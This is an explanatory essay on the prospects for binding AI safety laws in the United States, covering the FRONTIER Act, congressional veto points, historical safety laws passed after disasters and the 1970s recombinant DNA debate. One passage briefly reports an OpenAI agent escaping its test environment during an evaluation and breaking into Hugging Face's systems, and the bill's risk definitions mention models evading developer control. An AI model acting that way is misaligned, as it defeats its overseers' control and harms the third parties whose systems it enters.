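# The prospects for binding AI safety laws in the United States and other democracies

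## What counts as a binding AI safety law, and how Congress passes one

Legislatures write AI safety laws to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some deal with everyday harms, such as chatbots that endanger children. Others deal with rarer and larger harms from the most capable systems, such as mass casualties or enormous damage, which could happen if, for example, a system helps someone build a weapon or its developer loses control of it. At the beginning of December 2026, the United States had no federal law against these larger harms. Several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, some with sponsors from both parties, but the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

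### Binding law and its substitutes

A law is binding when public authorities can enforce it with a penalty, an order or a lawsuit. Much of what governments and companies have announced about AI is not binding in this sense.

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Donald Trump. According to the Associated Press, the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. A company could therefore abandon it without breaking the law, though it might embarrass itself.

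An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. In June 2026, Trump signed one that asked developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order required agencies to set up the review but let developers decline it. A December 2025 order had told agencies to challenge state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

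The distinction is less clear when an administration uses powers that it already claims. Also in June 2026, the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public. Lawmakers of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and by the end of the month the Commerce Department had rescinded the controls. The controls were certainly compulsory, but a rule that one department can impose and drop within a month is a weak substitute for a statute.

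Technical standards are another substitute. A standard describes how to do something, such as test a model before release, and it binds nobody until a law or contract refers to it. The nearest example is the draft framework for new model releases that the White House shared with the leading AI companies in July 2026. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that no version was public by the end of that month.

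By contrast, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would be binding law if Congress passed it. It would require large developers to write a plan for managing severe risks, publish it and comply with it. The federal Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors.

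### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The models that qualify change over time, but a law needs a definition that people can check. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on such models, tied the term to capabilities dangerous enough to cause severe harm. But nobody knows for sure which models have those capabilities until someone has built and tested them.

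The FRONTIER Act instead covers a general-purpose model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, but it is only a proxy for danger. The bill lets the responsible official raise the threshold but not lower it, so a model below it that turned out to be dangerous would not be covered until Congress amended the law.

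Catastrophic risk, in the same bill, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to be of a listed kind:

- the model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
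- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The harm must come from a "single incident," so harm that builds up over thousands of small events does not count, however large the total. A fall in share prices does not count either. Under the bill, independent verification organizations, outside bodies that the Commerce Department would license, would judge whether the very largest developers control these risks adequately.

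### A bill's way through Congress

A federal bill has to pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical form and then go to the president. Congress has many veto points, which are stages at which one person or group can stop a bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) sets out the sequence of stages.

Once a member introduces a bill, it goes to the committee responsible for its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can take up, and the chair largely decides which ones go further. The committee may hold a hearing, where witnesses testify. To advance the bill, it holds a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then, by majority, on sending the bill to the full chamber.

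A broad AI bill faces an extra problem here because it falls under the jurisdiction of many committees. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight of them. The two then split it into separate bills, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Eleven of these got through the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which is pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

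The majority party's leaders decide what comes to a vote on the House floor. Most bills go through a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, forbids floor amendments and requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. Other bills need only a simple majority, but the House must first adopt a special rule setting the terms of debate. A House majority can therefore usually pass a bill it wants, though the Speaker can usually keep a bill from reaching a vote.

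In the Senate, most questions have no time limit on debate, and a simple majority cannot impose one. Senators can therefore filibuster a bill, which means holding off the final vote or threatening to. To end debate, sixteen senators file a cloture motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths agree (normally 60 senators), at most 30 more hours of consideration follow, and the final vote then needs only a simple majority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, most bills face this obstacle twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. The threat of a filibuster alone may persuade the majority leader not to call up a bill, or persuade its supporters to accept changes they dislike.

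In practice 41 senators can stop a bill that the other 59 want. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for spending and tax bills, needs only 51 votes, but strict limits on its contents make it an awkward fit for rules on AI developers. Mesa (2026) notes in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* that the Democrats who take over the Senate in January 2027 will be four votes short of the 60 they need. He also describes a proposal by one senator from each party to let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. That would help AI bills with sponsors from both parties, but the proposal needs 67 votes to be adopted.

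If the two chambers pass different texts, they must agree on one. They can send amended versions back and forth until one chamber accepts the other's, or appoint a conference committee of members from both to write a compromise. Each chamber must approve that compromise without amending it.

The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does neither, it normally becomes law without his signature. Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so if every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain the veto. Successful overrides are rare, so Congress usually has to accommodate the president's position much earlier in the process. Trump holds the veto until January 2029, and even the most sweeping of the five filibuster changes that Democrats were weighing could prove ineffective until then, according to Independent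 Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026).

### Shortcuts, deadlines and state law

Few bills go through every step in the textbook order. The Senate often sets its rules aside by unanimous consent, an agreement that takes effect if no senator objects. This is very fast, but any one of the 100 senators can block it. The Senate can still consider the bill under its regular rules after an objection.

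Congress can also attach a measure to a must-pass bill, one that it expects to pass every year. The standard example is the defense authorization act, which sets policy for the military. The version Congress passed in December 2025 included provisions on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Members who dislike an attached measure have to vote against the whole defense bill to oppose it. But supporters have to write a measure that the larger bill's negotiators will accept.

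Must-pass bills often come to a vote in a lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and January 3, when the new Congress begins. The old members still vote, including those who just lost their seats. The Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)* (2026) records such a session after every election since 2000. The session ends with a hard deadline, because a bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. If the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, has not passed by January 3, 2027, its sponsors must introduce it again and start over in committee.

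A federal AI bill also has to settle whether it will displace state AI laws, which is called preemption. Preemption can be partial. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would, for three years, displace state rules on how developers build models but leave in place state rules on how people use them. Under floor preemption, the federal law sets a minimum and displaces only weaker state laws. Lawmakers had not agreed by early December 2026 whether federal AI rules should preempt state ones at all, according to the Associated Press. A dispute over preemption can stop a bill from passing even when nearly everyone accepts its safety rules.

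Parliamentary systems have fewer of these obstacles. The government holds office because a majority in the elected chamber supports or at least tolerates it. A government with its own majority can usually pass its bills, since its members vote for them and it controls most of the timetable. In Britain, the unelected House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but cannot block them permanently. The harder stage is earlier, in the cabinet and ministries, where a promised bill can wait for years without a vote. But minority governments must bargain for support, Australia's elected Senate can block bills outright, and the presidents of South Korea and Brazil can veto them.

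### Demonstrations, incidents and disasters

Evidence that an AI system is dangerous can reach lawmakers as a capability demonstration, an incident, or a disaster. A capability demonstration is a test or release showing that a model can do something dangerous, before it has done harm. An incident is a harmful or unauthorized act by a system in the real world, short of a disaster. A disaster kills many people or causes very large damage. One episode can move from one category to the next. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent being evaluated escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, turning a capability test into an incident.

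Political scientists use a related term, "focusing event", for a sudden, visible, harmful event that draws the attention of the public and lawmakers to a problem at the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also mobilize interest groups, some of which try to keep the issue from getting more attention.

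The idea of a focusing event goes back to the political scientist John Kingdon, who also introduced the term "policy window" for a short period in which a recognized problem, a ready proposal and political support coincide. A focusing event can open such a window, though *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* cautions that the effects of these events vary across times and fields. A capability demonstration is not strictly a focusing event, because nobody has yet been harmed.

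*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes the idea, common among writers on AI, that a "warning shot", or limited disaster, would frighten governments and companies into cooperating. It models two developers racing to build human-level AI, each comparing the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. A disaster would harm both equally, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out of the comparison. Learning that a disaster would be worse than they thought therefore does not make waiting more attractive, and a developer that trusts its own system more than its rival's may even speed up. The exception in the model is a shock severe enough to make regulators impose liability. If the model is right, whether a warning shot slows the race depends mostly on how governments respond.

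### The claim, in five premises

One claim about how such laws pass is that lawmakers act once someone has shown them a danger concretely. In a September 2026 letter to congressional leaders, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, made a version of this claim and asked for a vote on their bill. They wrote that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do to computer infrastructure (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The claim holds only if five things are true.

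1. A demonstration convinces members of both parties. The members to watch are those who doubted the danger beforehand, since a bill's sponsors needed no convincing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that different people interpret the same evidence of AI risk differently, and asks which warning shots would matter to which decision makers.

2. Those members then treat the danger as a matter of public safety and not as a party question. This does not follow from the first premise. A member can accept that a danger is real and still think that rules would hand the lead to China, or hand the other party a victory. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said in the week of the senators' letter that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

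3. A workable proposal is ready. Alarm does not tell anyone which models to cover or which agency should be in charge. In 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation* still listed the definition of frontier AI among its open questions, along with the worry that strict rules might drive companies abroad.

4. The proposal survives every veto point, from the committee chair to the president, before the window closes or the Congress ends.

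5. The resulting law addresses the danger shown. Solender observes that crises are the most common occasion for cooperation between the parties, and gives as examples the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that Congress passed after the COVID pandemic and the attack on the Capitol of January 6, 2021. None of the three was mainly about pandemics or attacks on the Capitol. An AI scare could likewise end in a law about something else.

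All five premises must hold, so the overall odds can be poor even if each premise is fairly likely. If each had a four-in-five chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about one time in three. Passage of a law would not be enough to prove the claim, which also requires that the demonstration changed what lawmakers did. Congress might pass AI rules because a new majority wanted them anyway, or because someone attached them to a defense bill that few members would risk opposing.

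## 1937 to 1990: safety laws passed after disasters

Most of the evidence for the claim that lawmakers act once someone has shown them a danger comes from disasters. Between 1938 and 1990, Congress passed at least five major safety laws after disasters. In four cases, Congress was already working on a bill that could include the new rules. In the fifth, which concerned air traffic, the White House had a study under way.

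| Disaster and toll | Proposal at the time | Time from event to law | Votes | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937: about 105 deaths | Food and drug bill, before Congress since 1933 | 8 months | House refused, 59–27, to send the bill back to committee; Senate accepted the final text without debate | Safety data to the government before a new drug goes on sale |
| Thalidomide, to 1962: thousands of children born with deformities, nearly all abroad | Senator Kefauver's drug bill of 1961 | 3 months from the first major American news report | Unanimous in both chambers | Government approval before sale; evidence that a drug works |
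| Grand Canyon air collision, 1956: 128 deaths | White House study of air traffic | 26 months | Voice votes | One federal agency in charge of air safety and of civil and military airspace |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984: some 3,500 deaths | Renewal of the Superfund toxic-waste law | 22 months | Senate 88–8, House 386–27 | Local emergency plans; public reports on stored and released chemicals |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989: 11 million gallons | Oil-spill liability bills, stalled for 14 years | 17 months | Senate 99–0, House 360–0 | Double hulls, response plans, higher liability limits |

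### The 1938 drug act

Until 1938 the main federal drug law was the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforced. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, explains that the FDA could not stop the sale of even a lethal drug if the label was honest and the strength was as stated. Cavers was a law professor who helped draft the replacement bill in the spring of 1933 at the request of Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the bill that June. He later admitted that he had not read all of it before introducing it.

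The bill then spent five years in Congress. Food, drug and cosmetic companies were mostly small or medium-sized and spread across the country, so nearly every representative had some in his district. Newspapers and magazines depended on these companies' advertising, which the bill would have regulated, and they gave the bill little coverage. By Cavers's count, the *New York Times* put it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. President Franklin Roosevelt sent Congress one message in the bill's favor, in March 1935, but never made it a priority. The drafters also aroused suspicion by meeting with the industries before introducing the bill without showing them the text, and Cavers thought this suspicion never went away.

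The bill's likely supporters were also divided. Copeland gave up some provisions in his revised version of January 1934 to reduce the opposition, and the militant group Consumers' Research called the new version emasculated. Many liberal groups lost interest as a result, but the national women's organizations kept lobbying.

During these years the law barred the FDA from spending money to lobby Congress, so the agency assembled an exhibit of products over which the 1906 act gave it little or no authority. A columnist named it the "Chamber of Horrors." It included deceptive packaging, dangerous cosmetics, and medicines that had killed people. A prominent example was Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that would kill a diabetic who took it in place of insulin. The exhibit attracted a fair amount of publicity, partly because the industries attacked it so loudly. Yet Congress had this evidence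 of lethal products for four years without passing a law.

Party mattered less than other obstacles. Cavers notes that senators disregarded party lines in April 1935, when they voted 44 to 29 to limit the FDA's power to seize a mislabeled product in many places at once. A fight between two federal agencies killed the bill in 1936. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already policed advertising, though it could do little more than order an advertiser to stop, and did not want to share the job. Representative Sam Rayburn complained that nobody had lobbied harder on any bill in his 23 years in Congress. Copeland offered to let the FDA supervise only advertising that affected health, but the House rejected this by 190 to 70, and the session ended. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, but the House did not act on it that year.

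In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. According to Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, the company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. Selling the mixture without testing its safety was legal. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, it killed 71 adults and 34 children.

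The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 field staff to finding the rest of the product, and they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA had legal grounds to seize it because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Ballentine points out that if Massengill had called it a "solution," the FDA would have had no authority to seize it.

Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier versions of the reform bill, because they let the FDA act against a dangerous drug only after it was on sale. The bill's drafters had not attempted a licensing system in 1933, and Cavers later believed that anything more ambitious than their bill would have been politically infeasible. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill that forbade the sale of a new drug until the government had found it not unsafe, and the Senate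 passed it without debate. A similar text by Representative Virgil Chapman went into the main bill. Under the final version, a company had to submit its safety tests, ingredients and manufacturing methods, and could start selling after 60 days unless the Secretary of Agriculture delayed or refused the application.

On almost everything else the industries kept what they had won, and they won more after the deaths:

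- Advertising stayed with the FTC. In January 1938 the House voted 107 to 10 for a bill that settled this and refused to add civil fines for false advertising. Clarence Lea, the committee chairman, argued that fines were "not the practical way to deal with business men."
- Apple growers, who feared strict limits on lead and arsenic residues from their sprays, got a new way to challenge FDA rules in court. The House version would have let any one of more than 80 district courts suspend a rule nationwide. Negotiators softened it before the final vote.
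- Makers of patent medicines had to list their active ingredients, but had to give the amounts only for a set list of drugs. The original bill required the full formula.
- Food companies and publishers had already defeated a government system of quality grades in 1934, and soap makers had obtained an exemption from the cosmetics rules.

The deaths clearly led Congress to add the new-drug section to the law. They may also have sped up the rest of the bill, but a deal on advertising would probably have gotten it out of committee anyway. The FDA writes in its official history that the public outcry "propelled the bill itself through Congress." Cavers, who was closer to the events, wrote that there was seldom any doubt that some new law would pass, and that the fight was over how much would be left in it. Lea's committee held the drug bill while he fought to keep advertising with the FTC. The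 Senate gave way on March 14, 1938, and the committee reported the drug bill exactly one month later.

Carpenter and Sin (2007) studied this case in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* because scholars so often repeat that regulation follows tragedy. They used the records of the FDA, the American Medical Association and the congressional committees, along with Copeland's papers. They caution that a law passed after a tragedy was not necessarily caused by the tragedy alone. Another possible cause is how officials interpreted the event. FDA commissioner Walter Campbell told the public in 1937 that the poisonings would continue until Congress passed an adequate law, and he connected them to earlier deaths from other drugs. Carpenter later wrote a history of the agency, and a review of it in *Reason*, *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, describes FDA officials exploiting such opportunities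 to expand their influence. If this is right, the same deaths might have led only to a few lawsuits and a better label if the agency had been passive.

### Thalidomide, Grand Canyon, Bhopal and the Exxon Valdez

The 1962 drug law also began as a stalled bill that passed after a disaster, but it matched the danger less closely. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill followed hearings on drug prices, and by July 1962 it had little chance of passing. Then the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market. Doctors abroad had prescribed this sedative to pregnant women, and it had caused severe birth defects. Congress passed the bill within three months, without Kefauver's patent provisions.

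Kelsey had held back thalidomide under the 1938 act, so the episode showed the existing law working. Congress strengthened it anyway. *New Rules for New Drugs* explains that before 1962 a company could market a drug unless the FDA objected, and that afterward it needed the FDA's approval. The new law also required evidence that a drug does what its maker claims, although nobody had complained that thalidomide was ineffective as a sedative. *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024) argues that myths about the FDA's role led to decades of obstruction of useful drugs. But the law changed practice less than its text suggests. The FDA's commissioner testified in 1964 that a dictionary definition of safety would have taken insulin off the market, so reviewers had already been weighing a drug's effectiveness, according to the Cato Institute. Still, Congress did use a safety scare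 to pass a rule about something other than safety, which is the outcome the fifth premise warns of.

The aviation law took longest to pass. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where no controller was responsible for keeping them apart. Congress first funded radar and, in 1957, created a temporary board to modernize air traffic control, but authority remained split between civilian agencies and the military. In April 1958 an Air Force jet hit an airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. On May 20 a military trainer hit another airliner over Maryland, killing 12. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill to create a single aviation agency the next day. President Dwight Eisenhower signed it in August, three months after it was introduced and more than two years after the Grand Canyon collision.

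The Bhopal leak, which killed some 3,500 people, came from an Indian pesticide plant run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. In August 1985 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to the hospital. Congress was renewing Superfund, the program that cleans up toxic waste sites, and members added a chemical "right-to-know" title to it. The title's most far-reaching part made factories report their routine releases of toxic chemicals to the public every year. Even after Bhopal, the House approved reporting of this kind by only one vote, 212 to 211, in December 1985. The lopsided margins in the table are for the whole Superfund package. The title required companies and local authorities to plan and disclose, but it did not require any plant to be safer.

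The oil spill case is the most directly relevant to AI bills because it ended a dispute over preemption. The House had long wanted federal liability limits to displace state ones, and the Senate had refused. Birkland cites the Exxon Valdez as the event that ended this fourteen-year deadlock. After the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, the House could no longer sustain its demand and dropped it, and the final act left states free to impose stricter liability. Matejova's *Silver Linings* treats major oil spills as critical junctures, which can force institutions onto an unplanned path, but that is hard to reconcile with a bill that had been pending since the 1970s.

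### The atomic bomb and Three Mile Island

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an exception to this pattern because the American government had caused the harm deliberately. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed more than 100,000 people and showed what the weapon could do. Congress agreed that the danger was real but argued over who should control the weapon. A War Department bill of October 1945 gave the armed forces a large role, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put a civilian commission in charge. The Senate passed it without a roll call and the House by 265 to 79, and President Harry Truman signed it on August 1, 1946.

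The 1946 act was far stricter than any of the five disaster laws. It gave the government a monopoly on the material for bombs and reactors, and imposed heavy secrecy. No nuclear industry existed yet to object, and wartime secrecy had already made the technology a government matter. AI developers are private companies with large revenues and lobbyists, so the act is a poor guide to how the government would treat them. The test explosion in New Mexico in July 1945 could have shown the public what the bomb could do, without any victims. But the government kept the test secret until after Hiroshima, so we can't know what Congress would have done in response to the test alone.

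The famous accident at Three Mile Island, by contrast, led to no landmark statute. In March 1979 a reactor at the Pennsylvania plant partly melted down and released radioactive gases, causing no immediate deaths. President Jimmy Carter's commission of inquiry recommended replacing the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a single administrator, but Congress kept the five members. Congress tied reactor licenses more closely to emergency planning in a 1980 funding law, but most of the change came from the regulator, which, as the Open University notes, altered its policing and requirements. The regulator used its existing powers to order better operator training and changes to control rooms.

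Counting statutes can therefore understate an accident's effect on regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could tighten its rules within months because Congress had created a licensing system decades earlier. But no federal agency has comparable powers over frontier models, so the response to a similar AI accident would depend almost entirely on a new law.

### What turns a disaster into a law

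John Kingdon based his account of policy windows on 247 interviews with people in and around federal health and transportation policy in the late 1970s, together with 23 case studies. He found that a focusing event rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself, and usually has to reinforce an existing worry or come alongside similar events. He also found that advocates keep proposals ready for years and attach them to whatever problem becomes prominent. The drug and oil cases fit this pattern closely. The use of ready-made proposals also explains why the resulting law may be broader than the danger that prompted it, or address a somewhat different problem, as in 1962.

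The chance to pass a law after a disaster ends because public attention fades. *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how this happens. At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that something can be done. Their interest declines as they realize what a solution would cost and who profits from the present arrangement. Afterwards the problem gets only occasional attention, though agencies and programs created during the alarm often survive. Downs argued from examples, not measurements, so the essay does not estimate how long a legislature has to act.

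The five laws took between three and 26 months to pass. In all three cases that took more than a year, further accidents in the meantime helped the law pass: the 1958 collisions, the West Virginia leak, and a run of tanker spills off Rhode Island, Delaware, Texas and California after the Exxon Valdez. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists repeated events among the factors that separate significant reform from cosmetic reform, because they renew the pressure and give officials time to refine their proposals. The AI incidents of 2026 also came as a series.

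Balleisen's list includes the severity of the harm, whether it has clear villains and victims, and whether people feel that it could happen to them. People can feel this way about a disaster abroad. Thalidomide did most of its damage in Europe, but the company that planned to sell it in the United States had already given samples to American doctors. The Bhopal gas leak happened in India, but Union Carbide made the same chemical in West Virginia.

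Thomas Birkland, whose 1998 article the previous section described, did some of the most systematic work on these laws' origins. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His model, as lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarize it, explains the attention a disaster gets by its press coverage, damage and deaths, geographic scope, the number of groups that speak up, and the tone of the policy discussion. The model worked better for earthquakes than for hurricanes. After either kind of disaster, congressional witnesses talked mainly about relief. When no particular disaster was at issue, earthquake witnesses turned to the federal program for reducing earthquake damage, while hurricane witnesses still talked about relief. Earthquakes had a community of experts with a program to promote, which hurricanes largely lacked. That supports the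 third premise, that somebody must have a workable proposal ready. But Birkland's model explains only attention, and Congress can hold many hearings on a subject without passing a law.

### Disasters that produced no law

The table includes only disasters after which Congress acted, so it cannot show how often disasters lead to laws. Balleisen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge a similar limit in *Recalibrating risk*. They studied events that were typically followed by some regulatory change, to learn how such change happens rather than whether it does. They suggest mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as examples of crises that were not followed by significant regulatory change in the United States. Congress can also pass laws without a crisis, as it did when it created the acid rain program in 1990.

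Nearly every disaster in the table has a counterpart that did not lead to a safety law. In 1947 a cargo of ammonium nitrate fertilizer exploded in the port of Texas City, Texas, and killed nearly 600 people. Congress eventually voted compensation for the victims but passed no general law on chemical hazards in response. The Exxon Valdez spill was one of thousands of oil spills, as Environmental History's *Milestones* observes, and most of them changed nothing. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, killing 11 workers and causing a far larger spill than the Exxon Valdez. The House narrowly passed a drilling safety bill that summer, but the Senate never voted on it. Before the elixir deaths that led to the 1938 law, the diet drug dinitrophenol had blinded and killed people and the painkiller cinchophen had caused fatal liver damage while the food and drug bill sat in committee.

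In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, Kahn (2007) tested whether five disasters made individual representatives more likely to support new rules. The disasters were Love Canal (a toxic waste dump under a New York neighborhood), Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez. Kahn compared the same members' votes on 380 pieces of environmental legislation from 1973 to 2002 with their votes on 15 bills proposed right after the disasters, according to a summary of the study, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007). On average, members were less likely to support the bills tied to a disaster.

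The result does not mean that disasters make laws less likely. Bills written after a disaster may be more ambitious, and so lose members who would have backed something milder. Kahn also took the votes he studied from the League of Conservation Voters, an advocacy group that scores members on the environment and has good reason to pick contested votes, which tell members apart, over final votes like the 360 to 0 on oil pollution. But the finding does count against the first premise, that the demonstration convinces members who doubted the danger. Disasters may work mostly by getting a bill to the floor, where members who already supported it can vote for it and the rest don't want to be seen voting no. In that case, it matters most whether an AI demonstration persuades committee chairs and party leaders.

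## 1972 to 2008: risks foreseen before any disaster

In the 1970s, Congress had to decide what to do about a danger that scientists had described in detail but that had not yet hurt anyone. Biologists had learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They cut DNA at chosen points with enzymes, joined the pieces, and put the result into a bacterium that would copy it, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, researchers feared they might accidentally create a germ that could cause an epidemic.

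### The scientists' pause and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters into *E. coli*, which no one had done before. Another biologist telephoned with the first objection, and Berg postponed that part of the work. In June 1973 researchers at the Gordon Conference, an annual scientific meeting, learned how easily they could now join DNA from different sources, and they voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Berg led the resulting committee, which in July 1974 asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on those that spliced in DNA from animal viruses.

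About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that a panel of lawyers discussed legal liability on the third evening, and that one of them suggested the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The next day they agreed, with four or five people voting against, that most work should resume with safeguards and that some experiments should still wait. The safeguards included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

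Donald Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) a few months later, and the NIH turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines applied only to research that the NIH paid for. Other federal agencies then imposed them on their own grant recipients, and most companies chose to comply, as Johnson (1982) explains in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. A university could lose its grants for ignoring the guidelines, but a company faced no penalty.

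### The bills of 1977 and 1978

Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. He first responded with a bill, cosponsored by two Republicans, to create a commission on biomedical advances. It passed the Senate in 1976 but not the House, according to *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017).

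Local governments moved faster. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got Harvard and MIT to suspend their riskier experiments while a citizens' board studied them. In February 1977 the council let the work resume under rules that Time's *Doomsday* described as only slightly stricter than the NIH's. A few other towns also passed rules, as did New York and Maryland.

By the spring of 1977 a federal law looked very likely. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, writes that people were arguing over what the law would say and no longer over whether it would pass. A committee of federal agencies had concluded that only a statute could extend the guidelines to all research. Democrats held the White House and large majorities in both chambers, and the administration had its own bill. Members introduced at least a dozen bills in that Congress, and two of them got through committee:

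- Kennedy took the administration's bill and rewrote it. His version created a national commission of 11 members, six of them from outside biology, as Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. The commission would license laboratories, send inspectors, and fine scientists up to $10,000 per day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.
- The House bill, from Representative Paul Rogers, was milder. It would have applied the NIH's safety rules to all public and private research for two years, as a temporary measure.

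Scientists led the opposition, including some who had first asked for caution. In the summer of 1977, 137 people at that year's Gordon Conference signed a letter to Congress opposing the stricter proposals. James Watson, who had helped write the 1974 request for a pause, campaigned against any legislation. The opponents had new evidence from a June 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in infectious disease largely dismissed the idea that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous germ. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted the irony that a law was advancing just as some of those who had first raised the alarm were deciding that the work was safe.

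Universities worried instead that towns would pass their own rules. Harvard hired a lobbyist to get federal rules that would preempt, or override, local ones, and it withdrew its support for Rogers's bill when an amendment weakened the preemption provision. The chairman of the full committee, Harley Staggers, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. The version the committee approved in March 1978 included preemption. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that supporters of a federal law were divided, with some fighting for preemption and others opposing it just as hard.

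Neither bill reached the floor. Kennedy had backed away from his by the autumn of 1977, and in October the Senate's Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, had it set aside on the calendar. The House bill cleared two committees in the spring of 1978.

A breach of the guidelines did not revive the bills. Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that the NIH director had not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria, repeated the work with a certified carrier, and announced their success in May without mentioning the first attempt. *Science* revealed the first attempt in September, and a Senate subcommittee questioned the researchers in November. But the uncertified carrier turned out to be the safer of the two, and nobody had been harmed. In 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson III, who had chaired the hearing, introduced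 a bill that would have required only that private laboratories notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on it.

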